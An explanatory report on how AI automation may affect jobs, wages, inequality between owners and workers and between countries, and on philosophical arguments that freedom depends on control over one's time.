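Respondents gave lower estimates for their own jobs. The median knowledge worker thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 per cent of their hours, whereas their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 per cent. The 27 per cent figure is below even the modest scenario's 32 per cent of knowledge work. People may be underestimating the threat to themselves, or they may know about parts of their work that the eight tasks leave out.

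### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* traces most of the disagreement to two questions: how quickly AI will improve and overcome barriers to adoption, and how quickly it will create jobs. Korinek and colleagues' formula makes it possible to compare such assumptions. It gives the level that knowledge employment is heading towards once firms have adjusted. In the substantial scenario, that level is 4.8 per cent below the starting point. Changing one assumption at a time, and leaving the rest alone, gives these falls:

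| Assumption changed | Using the modest value | Using the extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| How much of AI's potential people use | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| How often AI works without a person | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| How many new human tasks appear | 3.2% | 6.4% |

Adoption matters most of the three. Changing any one assumption alone gives a much smaller fall than the 23.4 per cent that the formula gives when every assumption takes its extreme value. The formula multiplies its inputs, so two economists who disagree slightly about each one can reach very different totals.

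In late 2025 only 18 per cent of US firms used AI, and those firms used it for few of their tasks, but language models have spread much faster than most earlier technologies. AI also seems to be working more autonomously. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat app look like automation, compared with about three quarters of the requests that companies send through their own software. The substantial scenario assumes that the companies' higher rate of automation becomes typical, and the extreme scenario assumes an even higher rate.

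Of the scenarios' values for new tasks, the extreme scenario's zero is the hardest to reconcile with history. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks offset about half of displacement even in the weak decades after 1987. Anyone who expects no such offset by 2030 must believe that AI will learn new work as quickly as firms invent it.

The formula leaves out the time people need to find new work, because it affects how many people are unemployed along the way, not how many knowledge jobs remain. Search time also varies by occupation. Among unemployed people who find a job, 28 per cent of sales and office workers move outside knowledge work, compared with 10 per cent of managers and professionals, so a clerk may find it easier to leave office work than her manager. The median survey respondent expected the search to take about eight months. Korinek and colleagues say nobody can estimate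 the search time precisely yet, because AI has not displaced enough workers to measure.

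## Would human work keep its value if AI could do all of it?

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, AI can do at most half of all tasks. Economists have also asked what would happen to pay if AI could do every task, physical as well as mental. In this debate, they call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). They disagree less about whether people could find work than about whether it would pay enough to live on. No such AI exists, so the evidence consists of economic models and comparisons with earlier technologies.

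### Comparative advantage

The usual argument that people would still have work goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who used it in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would. Suppose the building-supplies firm can use either an AI system or its clerk for two jobs.

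| | Sets of accounts closed per hour | Disputes settled per hour | Accounts given up per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Clerk | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but the clerk has a comparative advantage in disputes. Suppose the firm rents the system for ten hours a day and has 16 disputes to settle. The system can settle them in 1.6 hours and close 168 sets of accounts in the remaining 8.4. If the clerk settles them in an eight-hour day instead, the system can close 200 sets. Her work lets the firm close 32 more sets of accounts a day, so there is some wage at which the firm gains by employing her.

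That wage may be tiny. The clerk's day saves the firm 1.6 hours of AI time, which is worth £160 if the system costs £100 an hour and £8 if it costs £5. The firm gains by hiring her to settle disputes in either case, but she can't live on £8 a day. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but wages can still be too low to buy food, as Barnett argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI.

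How bad £8 a day would be depends on what it buys. The clerk's day is worth 32 sets of accounts whatever AI costs, so if computing power alone could produce everything she needs, prices would fall along with her pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) develops this idea. In its model, each skill ends up earning no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace it. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows, but total wages don't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages.

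This proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land, energy and machines, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. But a clerk who pays rent and receives none could still be worse off, because that total can rise even if wages fall.

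### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett's argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or any other resource that nobody can make more of. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b × W^c. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L rises. An AI that can replace a person in any job counts as labour, so running millions of copies has the same effect as adding millions of workers.

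Taking 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as illustrative values for a, b and c, and keeping technology the same, wages change as follows.

| Growth in labour, including AI | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital grows as fast as labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 40% of the old level | 79% |
| 100 times | 16% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.4% | 25% |

The middle column shows the short-run danger. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the US railway network would take far longer, so AI workers could multiply before there was enough equipment for them to work with. In the right-hand column, investment has caught up and only the shortage of land holds wages down.

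Better technology could offset both effects. With 100 times as much labour and capital, A would have to rise by about 58 per cent to restore the old wage. Barnett thinks that because AI would also speed up research, this could happen for many years, but not for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more AI workers only make land and energy scarcer.

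Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor because when they fell too low, people died and labour became scarcer. With AGI, the floor would be the cost of running an AI worker, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. These are personal judgements, not results of the formula.

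### The horse argument

In "AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless", the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that comparative advantage would protect human workers. Many readers answered that it hadn't protected horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the US horse population fell 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles took over the horses' work.

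Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replied that people differ from horses in three ways. First, engines beat horses by a similar margin at every job, but an AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers and only two economists. Barnett's formula treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, which requires AI to be better than people by the same factor at everything. Even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes. Second, people can use new technology and equipment, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Third, people own the AI and will spend some of the income from it on things that other people make.

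The first point is weaker than it looks. The clerk earns four times as much settling disputes as she would closing accounts, because AI is 20 times as good as she is at accounts and only five times as good at disputes. But the cost of having AI settle the disputes still limits her pay. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less, if AI makes their products so abundant that prices fall faster than output per worker rises.

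A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What about the horses* wrote that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to raise, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes to start. AI time therefore won't stay scarce for long unless something such as chips or electricity limits it.

The second point is stronger, and Tabarrok now relies on it more than on comparative advantage. Over the past few centuries, the number of people competing for work grew enormously, but wages still rose because technology and investment grew faster. Barnett agrees that wages could keep rising this way for a while after AGI. The third point depends on what the owners want to buy.

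Tabarrok also describes how the argument could fail. Fairly expensive robots with human-level intelligence could replace many workers without speeding up research or raising incomes much. Or people could spend most of their lives and money in virtual worlds, on status goods that only AI can make.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path towards full automation. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recognising an expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do more of these tasks. New jobs don't add tasks to the list, because they only combine old ones in new ways. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, consists of deciding what you want, typing, reading and judging the result.

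The displacement effect lowers wages, as workers crowd into the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do. Investment raises wages by adding machines, which make the remaining human tasks more valuable because the tasks are complements. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent. Wages can therefore rise halfway through automation and still fall later.

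If there are always some tasks that machines can't do, wages depend on how fast the share of those tasks shrinks (r) and how fast capital can grow in the long run (G). In Korinek and Suh's numerical illustration, G is 18 per cent a year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Wages then grow at 2r a year if r is below 9 per cent, and at 2 × (18 − r) per cent a year if r is between 9 and 18 per cent. They collapse if r is above 18 per cent.

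| Human-only tasks shrink each year by | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 0%, after a collapse |

The first row resembles the past century in rich countries. The rates in the middle rows have no precedent because, in the model, machines do most of the work of making more machines. The pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Faster automation is good for wages up to a point, beyond which it outpaces investment.

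If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years and over five. In the five-year case wages collapse after about three years, and in the 20-year case they also collapse before the last task is automated. The starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output, which falls by almost two thirds to 0.5, the amount a worker in the model would produce without machines. This fits Restrepo's result, because his economy starts without machines, so workers have no help from them to lose.

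In a fourth simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail that it can't do. Wages collapse as in the five-year case and start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up. A clerk who was 55 at the start would probably have retired by then.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. When a fixed resource such as land or minerals earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour is no longer scarce after 25, even at the slow pace of automation in the table's first row. When AI also automates research, technology can improve so fast that wages grow again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two, so we can't tell from the model whether Barnett's long-run pessimism is right.

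They also consider a government that limits automation to keep wages growing. In the 20-year case, it starts to hold automation back around year 14, and wages keep rising. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### Work that people value because a person does it

Customers, as well as governments, could limit automation, because they may prefer work done by people. In *Transformative AI*, a Bank of England lecture, Korinek (2026) separates temporary obstacles, such as regulation and distrust of machines, from lasting roles for people in personal relationships, sport, the arts, religion and the oversight of AI. *What will remain for people to do* adds decisions that call for a person's moral judgement.

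In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed case that demand for human-provided goods and services would be large. He defines the *relational sector* as the goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and live performance. He argues that as AI makes other goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend more of their income on this sector. A similar shift happened in farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now, as people spent what they saved on food on other things.

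Richer households already spend more on such services. In 2022 the top fifth of US households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, compared with 21 per cent more for an AI-made print. This suggests people see AI products as easy to reproduce. The experiment is weak evidence of how much extra a patient would pay for a human nurse.

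Imas counts nearly 50 million US jobs in the more relational sectors. About 160 million people work in the US, so these sectors would have to more than triple to employ them all. The 50 million include people whom customers never meet, such as a hospital's billing staff. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational, because nobody has measured what customers would pay to keep a person doing each task.

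Imas's example of a relational job is a doctor who delivers the diagnosis while AI does everything else. If delivering it takes five minutes of a 20-minute appointment, one doctor can see four times as many patients, and three of every four doctors are needed only if patients want longer conversations. Customers' time also limits the number of jobs. If every adult received four hours a week of one-to-one service from tutors, carers and trainers who each worked 32 hours, one adult in eight would have such a job. For half of all adults to have one, every adult would need to receive 16 hours a week. Concerts would employ fewer people for the same amount of customers' time, because one performer can entertain thousands.

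In much office work, no customer cares who does the job. A firm that sends the clerk an invoice wants to be paid, and probably doesn't mind whether a person or a program reads it. The clerk could benefit from the relational sector mainly by leaving office work for a job there.

If AI did all other work, most income would go to the owners of AI, land and other capital, so most of the money for human work would have to come from them. They might not need to spend a large share of their income to keep workers' total pay at its current level. Workers now receive about 60 per cent of national income, so in an economy ten times the size, 6 per cent would give them the same total pay. If the owners reinvested half of all income, workers would have to receive 12 per cent of the rest.

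Even 6 per cent is a lot by current standards. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, points out that the arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of US GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6 per cent. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, first shows how a mild preference for human work could grow into a large share of spending. Imagine that machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1:

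satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. With L fixed at 1, human services take 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. At that point, people have so many machine-made goods that an extra one is worth almost nothing to them.

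Trammell doubts that this will happen, because the limit of 10 rises whenever somebody invents something new. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. Human services also take up time that people could spend on ever better machine-made entertainment. Imas's figures show what richer people buy from today's range of goods, so they can't rule this out. However, Imas's claim is narrow enough to hold even if labour's share of income shrinks a great deal, because the relational sector could still employ many people, at least in rich countries. Trammell doesn't predict lower pay either, and thinks the simplest models imply rising wages.

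Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, accepts that relationships may be what remains if AI can do all work, and worries about what that would be like. Collier's examples are courtiers at Versailles, upper-class women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston, all groups in which standing depended on whom people knew. Members spent much of their energy guarding their place, and in Boston boys could be bullied for wanting an office job. These groups are poor models for a nurse on a hospital's payroll, who has a contract and colleagues. The comparison fits better where a worker depends on a few rich clients, which is more likely if the owners of AI are the main customers.

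### When each side would be right

Wages would keep rising if AI remained unable to do some necessary work and investment grew faster than that work shrank. Even if AI could do everything, wages could still rise if technology saved land and energy faster than additional AI workers used them up. Neither condition protects every occupation, so a clerk could lose her income while average wages grew.

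Average wages would fall sharply if automation advanced faster than investment, even for a few years and even if AI never learned to do everything. They would stay below subsistence only if AI did nearly all the work that people will pay for and land or energy became so expensive that a day's work no longer bought a day's food. The relational sector could prevent this if people with income from capital wanted many hours of other people's time, not just the time of a few famous performers.

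Barnett expects that people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity, although how depending on this income would affect their control over their time is a separate question. The warning sign in Barnett's model is food, rent and power becoming more expensive relative to pay while the things AI makes become cheaper. Average inflation could hide this, because falling prices would offset rising ones.

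## Who gains and who loses as work is automated?

Among people who already had jobs, AI has so far most clearly hurt those laid off from occupations exposed to it, who take longer than other laid-off workers to find new work. Researchers disagree about whether AI has lowered pay for people who keep their jobs. If machines replaced most labour, much more income would shift from workers to the owners of capital, and from countries that sell labour to countries that own machines.

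### Pay in exposed jobs

The most pessimistic estimate of AI's effect on US pay comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo. Edlich and Slok used Anthropic's records to sort 321 occupations by how much people use Claude for them, and compared real wages (pay after inflation) in the more and less exposed occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the exposed occupations, and employment did not measurably change.

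The 6.7 per cent figure is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that pay is 6.7 per cent lower than it would have been, not that an annual rise of 1 per cent has become one of 0.93 per cent. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year between them, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary.

Low earners lost most, with a shortfall of 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3 per cent among service workers, while top earners had no significant loss. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by paying people less instead of employing fewer of them, but data on wages and jobs can't show who received the gains. Slok had not been looking for damage, and in April he was still writing that AI was invisible in the economic data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's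 AI*).

The effect may be smaller than estimated, especially for low earners. Few service jobs involve much AI, so the 24.3 per cent probably comes from a small number of occupations. Low-paid workers' wages had also risen unusually fast during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, and part of the later slowdown may be a return to normal. Edlich and Slok themselves cite survey evidence that chat records overstate generic uses such as editing and programming. Some of the decline may also have begun before generative AI, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests.

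Neither the payroll study of young Americans nor Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found a loss that large, although the Danish data end in 2024 and employers in Denmark may set pay differently.

Other academic work finds losses among educated workers. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) estimates a significant negative effect of AI exposure for people with 16 years of schooling, roughly the level of a bachelor's degree. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that the extra pay that comes with education shrinks as an occupation's exposure rises. In Beijing, exposure raised pay in occupations where few people competed for each job, but crowding pushed pay down. For example, if thousands of people learn to keep accounts with AI but customers don't buy more accounting, each of them can produce more but earns less.

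Freelancers have less protection, because their clients can lower the price with each new job. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies generally find lower demand or earnings for freelance tasks that AI can easily do, such as writing and translation.

Better-paid workers may have more to lose in the future. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates each occupation's exposure by how far AI could learn its tasks through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Using 94.5 million job records, it finds higher exposure at the top of the pay scale than at the bottom. Exposure is 37.0 for entry-level jobs, 42.9 for mid-level jobs and 34.2 for executives. These scores measure what AI could learn, so they can be correct even if low earners have lost the most so far.

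Some workers gain from the construction of data centres for AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with its estimate of 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. The gains and losses go to different people. Goldman sees the job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). A graphic designer would need years of training to become an electrician, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

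### What a layoff costs

Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), which covers layoffs from any cause, reports that 66.1 per cent of them had found work by January 2026. Another 18.3 per cent were looking for work, and the rest had left the workforce. About 49 per cent of those back in full-time work earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the survey two years earlier.

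Re-employment rates differed little by occupation. They were 69.2 per cent for sales and office workers and 65.3 per cent for managers and professionals. The difference by age was larger, with rates of 72.9 per cent for people aged 25 to 54 and 57.3 per cent for those aged 55 to 64.

Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, used the same survey to compare people who lost AI-exposed jobs with other displaced workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that those who had lost exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work. The difference was about five weeks for people aged 35 or over and three weeks for younger people. A clerk on £30,000 a year would lose £2,500 in pay over an extra month without work. Lichtenberg adds that the new job is also AI-exposed, so the clerk could lose that job to AI too.

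Mei also found these workers about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. This figure is less certain because the survey took place in January 2026, when few people laid off in 2025 had been out of work for a full year. The comparison also groups workers by occupation, so it includes people in exposed jobs who were dismissed for reasons unrelated to AI.

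*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study of job losses from earlier technologies, in which Mei and Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations. They identified the occupations that lost the most jobs to technology in each decade since 1980 and tracked people who had lost jobs in them. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew almost 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

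Suppose three clerks each earn £30,000. One keeps her job, and her pay rises by 15 per cent in real terms over ten years, to £34,500. On Goldman's figures, a clerk displaced by technology from a similar job would end up on about £31,500, and one who lost such a job for another reason on about £33,000.

Mei and Rindels attribute much of the damage to *occupational downgrading*, in which people move into more routine work because the technology that displaced them also made their skills less valuable. When people who lost jobs to technology found work again, their pay fell by over 3 per cent more than other displaced workers' pay did. Those who lost their jobs between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, mainly because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age.

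Younger, urban and university-educated workers lost about half as much over the decade as others displaced by technology, because they changed occupation more easily. This doesn't settle whether AI will hurt young people less, since the data exclude graduates who were never hired. Workers who retrained within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Retraining may explain only part of this difference, because people who enrol on courses may be more determined or have more savings.

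### Why owners of capital could gain

Income moves from workers to owners when an extra machine replaces workers rather than requiring more of them. If the building-supplies firm buys another delivery van, it needs another driver, and competition among firms for drivers raises drivers' pay. If it buys a van that drives itself, the money that would have paid a driver goes to the owners of the firm, the van maker and the software company.

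The difference comes down to the elasticity of substitution, this time between capital and labour. Below 1, each machine earns so much less as machines multiply that the owners' share of income falls. Above 1, the owners' share rises. If the elasticity, σ, is constant and technology doesn't otherwise change, the standard formula is:

new ratio of owners' to workers' income = old ratio × (growth in capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

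Owners now receive about 40 per cent of US income, so the old ratio is 40 ÷ 60.

| Elasticity σ | Owners' share if capital per worker grows 10 times | Owners' share if it grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 68% | 87% |

This formula was central to the argument over *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2013 book in which the economist Thomas Piketty predicted that inequality would keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Semieniuk (2017) points out in *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution* that Piketty's account of the falling wage share depends on an elasticity of substitution above 1. Hassett writes in *Piketty's Capital in the 21st Century* that most estimates are nearer 0.6.

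Piketty inferred a high elasticity because capital had grown relative to income in the past without its share of income falling. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, objected that much of this growth came from rising prices. If a house doubles in price, its owner is richer, but the economy has no more capital to work with. Semieniuk similarly argues that Piketty measured wealth rather than capital.

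### Trammell and Patel's argument

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) accept that Piketty was wrong about the past but argue that AI will probably make him right about the future. They consider what they call full automation, in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service or a close substitute. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would not require their work. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would then be above 1, and almost all income would go to owners of capital.

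In 2023, the wealthiest 1 per cent of US households owned 54 per cent of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. Any extra dividends paid to households would be divided in the same proportions. The average household in the top 1 per cent owned about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half.

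The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home, which contributes nothing to producing AI or robots. Many AI companies were also still private when Trammell and Patel wrote, so ordinary savers couldn't buy their shares directly. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Owning an AI developer may matter less than this suggests, because most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to businesses other than its developers. Railways, for example, mostly enriched people who traded the goods they carried.

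Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For US income before redistribution, it is now 0.42. They expect that full automation would raise it to about 0.95 if everybody saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

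They expect inequality to keep rising after that, because rich people save more and can invest in things that small savers can't. Suppose a large fund earns 8 per cent a year and a small saver 5 per cent, and both reinvest everything. If the fund starts out 100 times as large, after 50 years it will be about 409 times as large. In the past, rising wages limited this process, because more capital made workers more productive and lowered the return on capital, but full automation would remove that limit.

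Trammell and Patel's argument that labour's share of income will fall depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, which they reach by assuming full automation. Past estimates of this elasticity can neither support nor refute the argument, because they come from a time when machines needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that labour's share might rise instead if people remained necessary for some important goods and services. Readers who expect a large part of the economy to consist of human company and care therefore have a reason to reject the conclusion, even if they accept everything Trammell and Patel say about who owns shares.

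The prediction of ever-growing inequality also requires fortunes to last. Wars, taxes, careless heirs and large gifts to charity have broken up fortunes before. Trammell and Patel reply that AI may make the world more stable and that trusts already let rich people limit what their descendants can spend. They are less sure that rich investors will keep earning higher returns, because AI could help small savers pool their money or judge the value of private companies.

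They propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital. The usual objection is that it would discourage investment and so lower wages. Mayr finds in *Taxing Capital in the Presence of Trickle-Down Effects* that the bottom two-thirds of Americans by income would gain from higher capital taxes despite lower wages, but that estimate is for an economy that still needs workers.

### Countries that sell office work

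Some countries, such as India and the Philippines, earn money by doing office work for firms abroad. Suppose a British firm pays a company in Manila £8,000 a year for each clerk who processes its invoices, then switches to American software that costs £2,000 a year for each clerk replaced. For each clerk, the British firm saves £6,000 a year, the American company gains £2,000 in sales and the Philippines loses £8,000 in exports. The Philippines loses the jobs, while most of the productivity gains, which might have created other jobs there, go to Britain and the United States.

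The US government could tax Americans who gain from AI to compensate Americans who lose, but the Philippine government has little power to tax the shareholders of British and American companies to compensate Filipinos.

Low wages may protect the countries that export office work for a while. Software that saves £28,000 by replacing a British clerk on £30,000 would save less by replacing a lower-paid clerk in Manila, so firms have more reason to automate the British jobs first. They may also send more work to Manila if a clerk there can use AI to do tasks that used to need an expensive accountant. Both advantages shrink as AI needs less checking. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) estimates that 300 million jobs worldwide are exposed to automation by AI, but exposure alone doesn't show which countries would lose jobs.

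Poor countries that don't export office work could also lose from automation. Over the past 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who became far more productive once they had modern equipment. Trammell and Patel, drawing on work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, argue that full automation would slow or end this catch-up, because machines would produce as much in a rich country as in a poor one with plenty of workers. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with, so a country that started with a tenth of another's capital per person would still have about a tenth of its income per person.

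Poor countries would still benefit as customers, for example if AI made medical advice and teaching cheap. Those with oil or other energy could also attract data centres, as the Gulf states are doing. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. A government could instead buy shares in foreign companies while its people still earn wages from exports, but the countries that most need this income have the least money to invest.

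## Why would freedom depend on control over one's time?

Economists can estimate how the accounts clerk's pay would change if software took over her invoices, but they say less about whether she would be freer. Some philosophers argue that she would need control over her time to be free. Their reasons are that life is short, that people need time to use their other rights, and that anyone who can dictate another person's hours has power over that person. Most of them were writing about ordinary employment, not AI.

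### Marx's realms of necessity and freedom

In *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 from unfinished manuscripts, Karl Marx divides life into a realm of necessity and a realm of freedom. The realm of necessity is the work people must do to feed, clothe and house themselves. Every society has to do this work, and it grows as people want more, though their power to satisfy those wants grows too.

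Marx thinks people can have some freedom within necessary work if they organise it together, spend as little effort on it as possible and do it in conditions fit for human beings. But he thinks true freedom begins only beyond this work, when people develop their abilities as an end in itself. Since somebody always has to do the necessary work, people become freer by finishing it sooner, and Marx calls a shorter working day the "basic prerequisite" for true freedom.

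Marx compares two working days to show how higher productivity makes a shorter day possible. In the first, a 12-hour day, workers spend 9 hours producing what they live on and 3 producing a surplus for the owner. In the second, they are productive enough to cover their own needs in 3 hours, so a 6-hour day still gives the owner 3 hours of surplus. However, the owner could instead keep the 12-hour day and take 9 hours of surplus, so the day gets shorter only if somebody decides to shorten it.

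The philosopher Frederick Neuhouser argues in *Time and Timelessness* (Neuhouser, Ypi and Suther, 2021) that Marx confuses work that meets a need with work that people do only as a means to something else. A father who cooks for his children is meeting a need, but he may also value the cooking for its own sake. In Neuhouser's view, work is unfree when it matters to the worker only as a means, whether or not it meets a need. If he is right, changing the work can make people freer, as can shortening the working day.

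### Hägglund's argument from a finite life

Martin Hägglund, a professor of comparative literature at Yale, builds on Marx in *This Life* (2019). Hägglund's argument starts from the claim that our choices matter to us because our time will run out. If we expected to live for ever, Hägglund writes in an essay published alongside responses by Neuhouser and colleagues, we would never feel that anything was urgent, or even understand what it means to do something sooner rather than later.

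The second step defines freedom as being able to ask what we ought to do with our time. An animal can pursue food or a mate but can't question those goals, whereas people can question and change theirs. If somebody or something had already settled what we should do with our time, we would not be free.

The third step applies this to employment. A life is made of a limited amount of time, so the book concludes, in a line quoted by The Point, that by selling my labour time for a wage I am "necessarily selling my own life". A clerk sells 40 hours a week, and her employer largely decides what she does with them.

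Hägglund (2020) argues in *What Is Democratic Socialism?* that someone who mows a lawn only to earn a wage is unfree while doing so, but someone who mows it because they care about green spaces in their town can be free. Hägglund therefore does not conclude that people should work as little as possible, and uses the term *socially available free time* for time spent on activities that people recognise as worth doing in themselves, including necessary work. In Hägglund's view, a good society would measure its wealth by how much of this time it has, which requires abolishing wage labour. Hägglund rejects a guaranteed basic income as a version of capitalism, because the income has value only if other people still sell their time.

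The first step is stronger than the argument about wage labour requires. That argument requires only that hours spent on one thing are not available for another, which would be true even if people lived for ever. An immortal clerk still could not spend the same Tuesday both at her desk and with her children. Some choices would also still be urgent, because people could miss a friend's wedding or lose a lover.

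The claim that selling one's time makes a person unfree is harder to defend. Many people work both for the money and because they think the work matters. The clerk may chase late payers because she needs her wage, and also take pride in keeping a small firm solvent. We can't then use Hägglund's distinction between ends and mere means to judge how free she is.

The writer Benjamin Kunkel objected on more practical grounds that somebody has to do the jobs nobody enjoys, and that a wage is the way to get people to do them. He called the alternative a "pipe dream". Hägglund replies that people in a free society would still have formal duties, but would carry them out because they saw the point of the work, not because they feared poverty. Technology would take over tasks that are only a means to an end. Whether enough people would then clean the sewers is an empirical question, so philosophical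 argument can't settle it.

Kunkel also argued that if free time is what matters, the idle rich must be the freest people alive. Hägglund denies this, because free time is not the same as leisure. The idle rich depend on people who serve them only because they need the money, and Hägglund thinks nobody can be fully free in such a relationship. By this demanding standard, the clerk would not be fully free even if she retired on a good pension, as long as other people had to work for wages to supply what she bought. A reviewer in The Philosopher complains that the argument is closer to the Victorian critic John Ruskin's moral preaching than to Marx's economics. That may be true, but a moral argument about time can be right without a theory of how capitalism works.

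### Why rights need time

Julie Rose, a political theorist at Dartmouth College, argues that citizens have a claim to free time, and her argument doesn't require anyone to reject wage labour. *A précis of Free Time* (Rose, 2017) summarises her 2016 book *Free Time*. Her argument starts from the *effective freedoms principle*, which says that citizens are entitled to a fair share of the resources they generally need to use their legal freedoms. For example, a right to vote is of little use to someone who can't get to the polling station, and getting there takes time as well as a bus fare. Worshipping, campaigning and seeing friends also take time, so anyone who accepts the principle for money should accept it for time.

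Rose defines *free time* as time that people don't need to meet their own basic needs or those of their dependants. American workers made a similar argument in the nineteenth century, complaining that they had churches, schools and libraries but no time to use them. They demanded eight hours for work, eight for rest and "eight hours for what we will".

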